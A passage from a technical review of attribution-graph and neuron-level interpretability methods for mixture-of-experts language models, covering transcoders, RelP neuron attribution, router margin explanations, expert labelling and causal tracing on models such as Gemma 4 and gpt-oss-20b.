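A design with fewer parameters could keep one decoder vector per layer pair and project it onto the subspace that each selected expert can write to. The projection would come from the model's own weights and add no trained parameters, but it would be the same for two experts that respond differently within the same subspace. Nobody appears to have published a test of either design.

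Accurate decoders alone would not make the graph faithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty favors solutions that skip features in the middle layers, since one early feature incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of several. In a mixture-of-experts model, the skipped steps can include a routing decision. For example, a feature for French text at layer 5 might directly write what a particular expert at layer 20 usually adds to French text. If an intervention moved the token to a different expert, an ordinary cross-layer feature would still write the first expert's contribution.

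Separate decoders would prevent that error as long as layer 20's router could choose again, but they would not help if the source features also belonged to expert banks. When the router at layer 5 drops an expert, that expert's bank closes, and its features stop writing to layer 5 and all 25 layers after it. In the model itself, the dropped expert's output disappears only from layer 5, and later layers compute their outputs from the changed input. Expert banks that write only to their own layer avoid this problem. At the width Bistras and Johnson used, a set for all 30 layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B would have about 11 billion parameters, a thousandth of the number for the expert-specific cross-layer decoders. The drawback would be longer graphs, because the same information would pass through a feature in one layer after another.

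## Can the experts' own neurons replace the transcoder?

If the experts' neurons can serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, nobody has to train a dictionary or decide how many features each expert needs. A neuron graph also has no error terms, because the neurons compute the layer's output exactly. But neurons are often polysemantic, which is why researchers turned to transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this drawback is smaller than most researchers assumed. They worked with dense models, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies their method to mixture-of-experts models.

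### How RelP traces through neurons

In the gated feed-forward layers of most current models, the activation $a$ of a neuron is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are dot products of the layer's input with two of the neuron's weight vectors, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the layer's output. Arora and colleagues use $a$ as the node. Earlier work often compared sparse features with the entries of the layer's output vector, and circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from $a$.

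Their attribution method, RelP, makes the model linear on one prompt with four rules:

- It freezes the normalisation denominators.
- It freezes the attention patterns.
- It freezes $\sigma(g)$, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, it halves the gradient to each. This is called the half rule.

The original circuit-tracing method already freezes the normalization denominators and the attention patterns. Neurons also need the rules for $\sigma(g)$ and for products because a neuron, unlike a transcoder feature, multiplies two values computed from its input.

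If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, then $\sigma(g)$ is 0.88 and the activation is $0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$. The ordinary gradient would credit $g$ with 5.28 and $u$ with another 5.28, twice the activation in total. With the half rule each gets 2.64, and the parts add up to the whole. An edge from a source neuron $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

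with the derivative taken in the linear version of the model. Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at any feed-forward layers in between, so that an edge measures only a direct effect.

The sum is exact on the prompt but inaccurate for larger changes. If one earlier neuron supplies all of $g$ and $u$ and its activation halves, RelP predicts that the target's activation falls to 2.64. But $g$ becomes 1 and $u$ becomes 1.5, so the target's activation actually falls to 1.10. A transcoder feature that stays above its threshold would respond linearly to the same change, so checking with interventions is even more important for neuron graphs than for transcoder graphs.

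Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They set every neuron outside a circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, similar to the best circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for the Integrated Gradients baseline.

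Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the model. RelP found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. However, 257 neurons for one short question is too many for a person to read easily, and the researchers list the lack of a principled way to cluster them as a limitation.

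### Why expert routing makes neurons more attractive

A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show this by joining the experts' hidden activations into one long list, each multiplied by its expert's gate weight:

$$y = \sum_{j} r_j W^{down}_j h_j = \big[W^{down}_1 \cdots W^{down}_N\big]\begin{bmatrix} r_1h_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_Nh_N\end{bmatrix}$$

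Here $h_j$ holds the neuron activations of expert $j$, and $r_j$ is zero for every expert the router did not select, so most of the list is zero on any one token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives layer sizes that show how much wider these layers are than dense ones with residual vectors of similar length.

| Model | Length of residual vector | Neurons in a layer | Neurons that run on one token |
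|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | 2,560 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2,816 | 92,224 | 7,744 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (dense) | 2,048 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,584 | 4,608 |

Gemma 4 has nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B but runs fewer of them on each token. If models put several concepts on one neuron because they have too few neurons, such a layer should need to do so less. Arora and colleagues suggest this as one reason newer architectures may suit neuron-level analysis.

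Another disadvantage of transcoders is their width. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise at least four features per neuron, which would mean more than 526,000 features for one Qwen3.5 layer.

A neuron that runs does not necessarily matter. SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all of the 7,744 neurons that run in each layer of Gemma 4 have some activation. Across 30 layers, that makes about 232,000 active neurons for a single token. Researchers still have to discard most of them, by activation or influence, before the graph is readable.

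### What dense models show about neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many copies of neurons in transcoders for dense models. They looked at four transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, two thirds of the way through each model. Copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionaries but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, because they fire much more often than other features. (This count uses a cosine threshold of 0.6.)

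The copies are also more dependable than the transcoder's other features. Two training runs of a 256,000-feature transcoder, differing only in random seed, shared about 20,400 features, and 12,600 of those were copies. Copies also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's derivative, which measures how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

Next they replaced the transcoder with the neurons, keeping only the few dozen strongest per token. On Gemma 3 4B this worked badly at first, with a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. They then trained one linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. With this correction, the replacement model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. Transcoders still explained much more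 of the variance. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the training loss for the linear map included KL divergence and a standard transcoder's does not.

Transcoders were also better than neurons at detecting rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 bigrams (word pairs such as "social security") and looked for the single unit that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the bigram in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. Neurons are thus a reasonable substitute in the later layers of dense models, where copies are common, but a poor one in early layers, where much of the computation seems to involve combinations of neurons.

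### Neuron graphs of Gemma 4 26B-A4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski began by inspecting a few graphs of two Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which routes each token to 10 of 512 experts, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In many layers, one routed expert seemed to dominate, and its neurons activated on texts with similar themes. The shared expert was also important, but most of its neurons were polysemantic.

They measured the pattern in RelP graphs of Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts covering code, non-English text, factual recall, sequence continuation and arithmetic. For each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons and computed a Gini index, which is 0 when every expert has the same influence and approaches 1 when one expert has all of it.

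The average Gini index among the routed experts was 0.92. Dividing each neuron's influence equally among the eight experts that ran on its token lowered the index to 0.62. It stays above zero because different tokens use different experts and some tokens matter more than others. Routing alone therefore does not explain the concentration. One or two experts accounted for most of a layer's routed influence.

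Pruning could exaggerate this result, because if only one routed neuron survives in a layer, its expert automatically holds all the routed influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore repeated the calculation using only layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph, and got 0.88 and 0.55. The concentration seems real, at least within these graphs, and it could help with the clustering problem that Arora and colleagues describe. Each neuron already belongs to an expert, so a graph could start with one group per expert and need little further sorting.

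In most layers, the shared expert outweighed all the routed experts together, though it has only 2,112 of the 7,744 neurons that run on a token. Pruning removed every routed neuron in the last five layers, 25 to 29.

The paper leaves open whether the routed experts matter less in some layers or the graphs understate them. The swaps by Xu and colleagues show that this model's routed experts affect its answers, but the swaps covered only one of the last five layers and averaged its effect with that of two earlier layers. A more direct test would be to remove the output of all routed experts in layers 25 to 29 and measure the change in the model's predictions. A large change would show that the routed experts matter in those layers.

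### The missing rule for the router

RelP has no rule for routers because Arora and colleagues developed it on models without them. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not state a rule either, although the choice of rule affects the quantity they measured. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* that attribution methods for dense models miss the interaction between routing and experts.

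The open question is how to treat the gate weight. If researchers freeze it, the expert's neurons get full credit for what they add to the layer. If they instead treat it as one more product and apply the half rule, half of the credit goes to the router's scores. The shared expert's output has no gate weight, so it would keep all of its credit.

Suppose routed experts contribute 60% of a layer's effect on some target and the shared expert contributes 40%. With frozen gate weights, the graph shows the same split. With the half rule, the routed neurons keep only 30 of their 60 points, so their share of the credit assigned to neurons falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%. The shared expert now appears to contribute more than the routed experts, although the model hasn't changed.

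This could explain part of the shared expert's lead if the software applied the half rule there. It is less convincing for layers 25 to 29, because halving the credit would push some routed neurons below the pruning cut-off, but probably not all of them in five consecutive layers.

Both Qwen models use linear attention in most of their layers, so RelP has no attention pattern to freeze there, and Shabalin and Piotrowski give no replacement rule. The choice of rule, such as whether to let the gradient run through the memory's updates or stop it there, could change the edges between tokens in the Qwen graphs. Gemma 4 uses ordinary attention patterns throughout, so its results avoid this problem and are more reliable than those on Qwen.

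For simpler questions that don't need a full graph, researchers can score neurons by their contribution to an output. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce one such score, Gated-LPI, which divides the increase in a token's log-probability among neurons. They use it to compare how mixture-of-experts and dense models acquire knowledge during training.

### Are the experts' neurons less polysemantic?

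Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts drawn from parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the concept from only $k$ neurons. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and varied $k$ from 1 to 64.

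If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe on one neuron should do badly, and probes should improve as the number of neurons $k$ grows. Dense models showed this pattern, but in mixture-of-experts models a probe on one neuron often scored almost as well as a probe on 64. The score is F1, which is high when a probe finds most examples of the concept and raises few false alarms.

To check whether this was only an effect of size, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. The two have about the same number of parameters in total, but the dense model uses seven times as many on each token. The OLMoE neurons still gave better probes. Across models, probe scores also rose as the share of experts selected per token fell. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

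The test favours the expert models in three ways. First, for each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best layer of a dense model but the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. That gives 32 candidates in OLMo-7B and 1,024 in OLMoE, and the best of more scores tends to be higher by chance alone. The number of candidates also grows with routing sparsity, from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it could account for some of the trend.

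The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which adds a further advantage because, as they acknowledge, the router has already acted as a coarse filter. With 8 of 128 experts selected, an average expert would see about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving 78 for the test. Routing can also change the mix of examples and non-examples. On a balanced set, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept, the same probe scores 0.95 unless the set is balanced again.

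Finally, a neuron can score well on a probe for a concept and still respond to other things. The bigram test described above checks for this by also looking at the text that most strongly activates the chosen unit. The table gives results for the first six layers of each model. AUC measures how well a probe on one unit separates the bigram from near misses, and a match means that the unit's top example contains the bigram.

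| Units | AUC with one unit, lowest to highest layer score | Bigrams matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons of routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, other neurons (apparently the shared expert's) | 0.723–0.873 | 0.9% |

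The dense Qwen neurons have an AUC of about 0.95 but almost never match, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. Routed experts do much better than dense neurons and about as well as the Qwen transcoder, which supports Herbst and colleagues' claim that routing makes neurons more specific. Part of the gain may again come from having more units to choose from. Gemma 4 has about 541,000 routed neurons in six layers, almost nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B has in six layers.

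Even so, four out of five bigrams had no matching neuron in Gemma 4's routed experts, and Gemma 3's transcoder matched nearly four times as many. This fits Yang and colleagues' point that each expert is still a dense network internally, so its neurons can share concepts just as those of a dense layer do. Similarly, in Shabalin and Piotrowski's graphs, features often seemed to be combinations of a few neurons within one expert. Overall, the evidence suggests that routed neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones, but labeling a node from its neuron's strongest examples will still often miss other things the neuron does.

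### Models trained to have readable experts

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make the model's own neurons easier to interpret. It uses ReLU inside the experts so that many neurons are exactly zero. Its router estimates from the experts' weights which of them would have the fewest active neurons on a token, and selects those. The design came from tests on small models trained on chess games, where the researchers could compare neurons with the state of the board. In those tests, wider hidden layers and, up to a point, sparser activations gave more interpretable neurons. MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and scored higher on interpretability than sparse autoencoders.

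*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of confusion, which is that all the selected experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer add their outputs to the same entries of the residual vector. In its design, MoWE, every expert reads the whole vector but writes to its own part. The paper's language models have 768 experts, each with eight hidden neurons and one output entry, and select 38 of them for each token.

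A language model described each entry from texts that strongly activated it, and the researchers tested the description on new texts. On their measure of how specific the descriptions were, MoWE scored 0.523, a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model's outputs 0.489, the dense model itself 0.375 and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model 0.268. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model's low score doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, because they studied neurons inside the experts and this test examined the entries that the experts write to.

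Mankash and colleagues traced the prediction "degrees" on the prompt "A right angle is 90" to four entries. When they copied the values of seven entries active on this prompt into a run on "A rectangle has four", the model's next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". They did this without a trained dictionary, but the entries stay separate only within one layer's output, because attention and later layers can mix them again.

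Both designs require training a model from scratch, so they cannot make the experts of Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 easier to read. Neither has been tested at anything near the size of those models. The MoWE language model has 274 million parameters and a cross-entropy loss of 2.417, compared with 2.22 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that used 3.3% more computation per token. Its perplexity is therefore about 22% higher, a substantial drawback for a developer who wants the strongest model for a given amount of computation.

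## Can a graph explain why an expert was chosen?

A graph with frozen routing does not show why the router selected its experts, but these choices are easier to explain than frozen attention patterns. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the prompt, whereas a router multiplies the token's state by weights that are the same for every prompt. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this router design, a single linear projection with a bias, as standard in current open models.

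### From a score to a margin

A router score therefore splits into edges just as a feature's pre-activation does, with the router's weight vector for an expert, $g_n$, in place of the encoder vector. Let the residual stream at the router be a sum of contributions, $h = \sum_c a_c v_c$, where $a_c$ is the activation of source $c$ (1 for embeddings and error terms) and $v_c$ is the vector that reaches this position, either directly or through frozen attention. If $\nu$ is the frozen normalisation denominator, the score of expert $n$ is

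$$s_n = b_n + \sum_c \frac{a_c\,(g_n\cdot v_c)}{\nu}$$

Each term is an edge, and the edges and the bias $b_n$ add up exactly to the score.

But an expert runs because its score beats others, not because the score is high. Let $p$ be the lowest-scoring expert that the router selects and $q$ the highest-scoring one that it rejects. The quantity to explain is the margin between them:

$$m = s_p - s_q = b_p - b_q + \sum_c \frac{a_c\,(g_p-g_q)\cdot v_c}{\nu}$$

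This is the smallest gap between any selected and any rejected expert, so it measures how close the router was to a different choice. In a router without a bias, $\nu$ can't change the sign of the margin, so freezing $\nu$ affects the gate weights but not the explanation of which experts ran.

Subtracting the two scores also cancels anything that raises both equally. One reason to expect such contributions is that developers often train routers with a penalty for using experts unevenly. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove for a simplified model that this penalty pushes the router to give any direction shared by all tokens the same effect on every expert's score. A graph of one score would include edges for that direction, but its contributions cancel in a graph of the margin.

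The table below uses invented numbers. A router keeps two experts, and experts 12, 37 and 80 have the highest scores.

| Source | Expert 12 | Expert 37 | Expert 80 | Margin of 37 over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component shared by all tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "Legal text" feature | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| "Open bracket" feature | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | +1.0 |
| Error term | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
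| Bias | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | +0.1 |

The router chooses experts 12 and 37. In a graph of expert 37's score, the shared component would be the largest source, at 3.0 out of 4.5, although it favours no expert. Expert 37's margin over expert 80 shows that the open bracket was decisive, because without that feature the margin would be −0.9 and expert 80 would run instead. The legal-text feature raises expert 37's score by 0.2 but expert 80's by 0.9, so it works against the router's choice.

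A margin compares only two experts, and an intervention can change which pair is at the selection boundary. If a researcher removes the legal-text feature, expert 37's lead over expert 80 grows to 0.8, so its selection looks safer. But expert 12 drops to 3.3, below expert 80's 3.5, and the router replaces expert 12 with expert 80. The margin also doesn't measure how much a swap would change the output, which Xu and colleagues estimate with their separate correction for expert switches.

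Javat and Kazakov applied this kind of margin to their models with a shared routing memory. More than 90% of the memory's contribution to the margin, ignoring sign, came from layers before the most recent one. If ordinary routers depend on early layers as much, a graph that goes back only one layer would miss most of the reasons for a choice. But this memory was designed to accumulate, so the figure may not apply to ordinary routers.

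### RouterInterp: describing experts by the features that select them

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use margins to describe the experts of two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. Their version works for any expert $i$:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i, \qquad c_{if} = z_f\,d_f\cdot\nabla m_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which expert $i$ has to beat to be selected. For the last selected expert, $m_i$ equals the margin $m$ above. The estimated contribution of feature $f$ is its activation $z_f$ times the dot product of its decoder vector $d_f$ with the gradient of the margin. This has the same form as an edge in an attribution graph. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

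To find the features that typically lead to an expert, Lasy and colleagues average the positive contributions over many tokens. A feature's score for an expert is its average on tokens where the expert ran minus its average on tokens where it did not. Each feature goes to at most one expert, and each expert keeps its top 45 features. This makes the lists distinctive, but a feature that helps select several experts appears in only one. Lasy and colleagues also note that the score ignores the autoencoder's error and the chance that removing a feature changes which expert sets the threshold, as in the example above.

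To check whether the features carry enough information about routing, they trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict whether that expert would run on a token. The table gives F1 scores averaged over experts for a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b and a later layer of OLMoE.

| Information given to the classifier | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | 0.296 | 0.564 |
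| The current and previous tokens | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| The largest entries of the residual stream | 0.586 | 0.666 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.730 | 0.740 |

Features have a much larger advantage on gpt-oss-20b, but it depends on the layer. Their scores range from 0.44 at layer 16 to 0.79 at layer 20. At layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream worst, raw entries predicted routing better (0.56). Some of the remaining error may arise because the autoencoders read the residual stream before the layer's attention sublayer, while the router acts after it. The features therefore miss whatever attention has just brought in from other tokens.

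Routing also depends on many features at once. At layer 20, a classifier that used one active feature per token scored 0.28, one with eight scored 0.62, and one with all 128 scored 0.79. A readable graph has room for a few edges into each margin, so it would usually show only part of the reason for a choice.

Lasy and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 5 to turn each feature list into one description of when the router picks the expert. For every feature, they gave it passages in which the feature was active, some where the expert ran and some where it did not. GPT-5.6 Luna used the description to predict which of 100 new passages the expert had run on. The expert had run on 15 of them. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the tokens that most often reach each expert. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

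A score of 0.49 still means many errors. In the version of the gpt-oss-20b test that kept 64 features per token, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64, so on average more than half of the predicted matches were wrong. Predicting that the expert always runs would score 0.26. The features do help, since the same procedure scored 0.42 when it used whole passages without grouping them by feature.

### Paths of experts across layers

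Ye and colleagues start from the same linear router but ask which part of a token's state can affect the choice at all. They stack the router's weight vectors into a matrix $R$ and use its singular value decomposition, $R = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, to find the directions that the matrix responds to. The columns of $V$ are those directions, and the state $h$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$h^{vis} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h^{blind} = h - VV^{\top}h$$

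The router-blind part, $h^{blind}$, contributes zero to every score. The router-visible part has at most one dimension per expert, so at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a graph, a feature whose decoder vector lies entirely in the blind part has no direct edge to any margin in that layer, however strongly it activates.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict the expert with the highest score, using about 2 million tokens and six models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert with 65% to 75% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn information that the current router can't use into the signal for the next one. But the comparison is uneven,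 because the blind part has many more dimensions for a probe to use. Probes on the blind part also predict the current layer's top expert with about 67% accuracy, although that part cannot influence the choice. This is a good reason not to infer the cause of a routing decision from correlations.

In the middle layers, information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the blind part. Ye and colleagues therefore expected routing there to follow a token's meaning more than its surface form. They suspected that a single choice among 32 experts was too coarse to show this, so they looked at sequences of choices. They recorded the top expert at each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, and grouped tokens that had the same sequence, or "expert path".

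Many of the groups contain related words from different languages. One has "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, and another has words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times followed visibly different paths.

These examples are suggestive, but matching on nine layers divides tokens very finely. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens that share one will often be similar for any reasonable router. Ye and colleagues ran a more informative numerical test. They clustered each part of the state separately at every layer, grouped tokens with the same nine cluster labels, and examined 100 groups of each kind. Groups from the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens per ten sampled, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. An automated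 check rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. The visible part therefore groups different words with similar roles, but its groups are no easier to interpret than those that mostly repeat one word.

An attribution graph could show a path as a chain of experts at one token position, but the chain alone would not show what caused each choice. Explaining the choices would still require each expert's margin. A path also leaves out the other experts that run at that position, which number three per layer in gpt-oss-20b.

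### What do experts specialise in?

Anyone who puts experts in a graph has to label them, and researchers disagree about what a label such as "expert 37" should mean.

Most experts in gpt-oss-20b received tokens from each of 16 collections roughly in proportion to the collection's size, although a few strongly favoured one. Lasy and colleagues measured this on 10 million tokens, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, to test a version of the oldest idea about experts, that they cover broad subjects such as law or biology. If that idea were right, a researcher could label expert 37 "medicine" once and reuse the label in every graph.

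Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, go further and argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They sorted the questions of the MMLU benchmark into nine domains and found the experts with the highest average gate weights in each. In all three models they studied, the sets for two domains had an average overlap of about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. If expert 37 belongs to such a committee, its node would appear in almost every graph and give little information about the prompt. However, the researchers measured routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end in much the same way whatever their subject, which could account for some of the overlap.

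Experts in early layers, but not later ones, seem to respond mainly to particular tokens or syntax. In those early layers, the node for expert 37 would add little to a graph that already has a node for the token. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but later layers did so less.

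Herbst and colleagues propose that experts carry out narrow tasks. After finding that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic, they tried to label whole experts automatically. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages with the largest peak contribution to the residual stream, measured as the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They also listed the tokens that the expert made more likely at those peaks. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from this evidence, and another model used the label to tell 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where it wasn't. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8 across selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

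Some labels are very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and a Qwen3 expert handles the names of Iranian provinces and counties. If expert 37 had a role this specific, its node would stand for an operation, much as a supernode does, and the graph would need little further labelling.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote test sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For example, an expert that completes set phrases should run at the last "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and raise the score of "room". The labelled expert was usually the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. It did not run in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts. This is good evidence that the labels predict selection. The top-eight ranking is weaker evidence of influence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert can usually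 reach the top eight just by being selected.

The labels describe the passages where an expert writes most strongly, and the expert may do other things on ordinary text. Lasy and colleagues tried the labelling method on their own test, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where the token list scored slightly higher. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero. The scores differ from the original ones partly because the original test had equal numbers of positive and negative passages, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

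A further measurement by Herbst and colleagues is weaker evidence for narrow expert roles than it may seem. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the mix of tokens each expert promotes differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign that experts have precise tasks rather than broad subjects. But splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower this type of measure, so some of the gap would arise even for an expert with a broad subject.

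Lasy and colleagues suggest instead that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They argue that putting topics that rarely occur together in the same expert reduces interference between them. Their evidence comes from the 20 features that best predict each expert. They grouped descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. A single coherent subject should give 1, and random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give

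$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The features are therefore more related than chance would predict, but still spread over many topics. Requiring a value of 1 is a strict test of the subject view, since a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. But clusters of unequal size would lower the chance value below 16.6, so the experts may be less coherent than the comparison suggests. Lasy and colleagues describe one gpt-oss-20b expert that responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components.

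On this view, "expert 37" has no fixed meaning across graphs. A graph could still label it for one prompt, using the features with the largest edges into its margin. In the invented example, the label would be "expert 37, chosen over expert 80 because of an open bracket". The same expert could have a completely different label on a medical prompt.

Neuron-level evidence partly reconciles these accounts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contributions, including the gate weight, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Many neurons specific to one domain were in experts that also contained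 neurons specific to other domains.

On separate text, the experts with an unusually large share of a domain's neurons still received 4 to 26 percentage points more of that domain's routing than of other domains'. Zhou and colleagues also found that the association between neurons and routing weakened but stayed positive after they adjusted for how often the router used each expert. An expert can therefore favour a subject without handling only that subject. A group of neurons within expert 37 would be a more precise graph node than the whole expert, which fits the observation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that features often seemed to use a few neurons of a single expert. Bistras and Johnson note that their separate dictionaries for each expert could directly test whether one expert handles unrelated topics.

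Labels also need checking at the token where the graph ends. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon. The experts diverged once the model started to answer the question. A label based only on prompt text could therefore miss what the expert does while the model writes, when many of the outputs that researchers want to trace occur.

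## What have causal tests on open mixture-of-experts models found?

Researchers can test expert labels the same way they test graph edges, by intervening on the model. Many of these tests use short factual questions, which have a single right answer to measure against.

Li and colleagues ran some early causal tests in a 2025 study of knowledge attribution. They scored each neuron by how much its output, multiplied by its expert's gate weight, raised the log-probability of the right answer. For each type of fact, they then blocked the routed experts that held the most of the 100 top-scoring neurons. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs a shared expert and 4 of 60 routed experts on each token, blocking ten experts reduced the mean reciprocal rank on capital cities from 0.71 to 0.40. (This score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) On birthplaces, it fell only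 from 0.85 to 0.81. In OLMoE, the capital-city score fell from 1.0 to 0.76. The paper's abstract reports this as a 76% drop, but the scores in its results give 24%.

Li and colleagues also traced routing back to attention. Suppressing one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE cut the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought the mean reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value.

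The paper does not report the effect of blocking ten other experts or suppressing a different head. Removing ten busy experts could lower the score whatever they specialise in. The 2026 experiments improve on this mainly by including such controls.

### Patching one expert instead of a whole layer

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* first patches the activations of whole layers, then divides the result among experts. Its prompts come from CounterFact, which pairs each true answer with a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The researchers measure the model's preference as the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one.

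They then corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which destroys much of the preference. Finally, they copy one expert layer's output at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run. The rescue is the amount by which the preference recovers.

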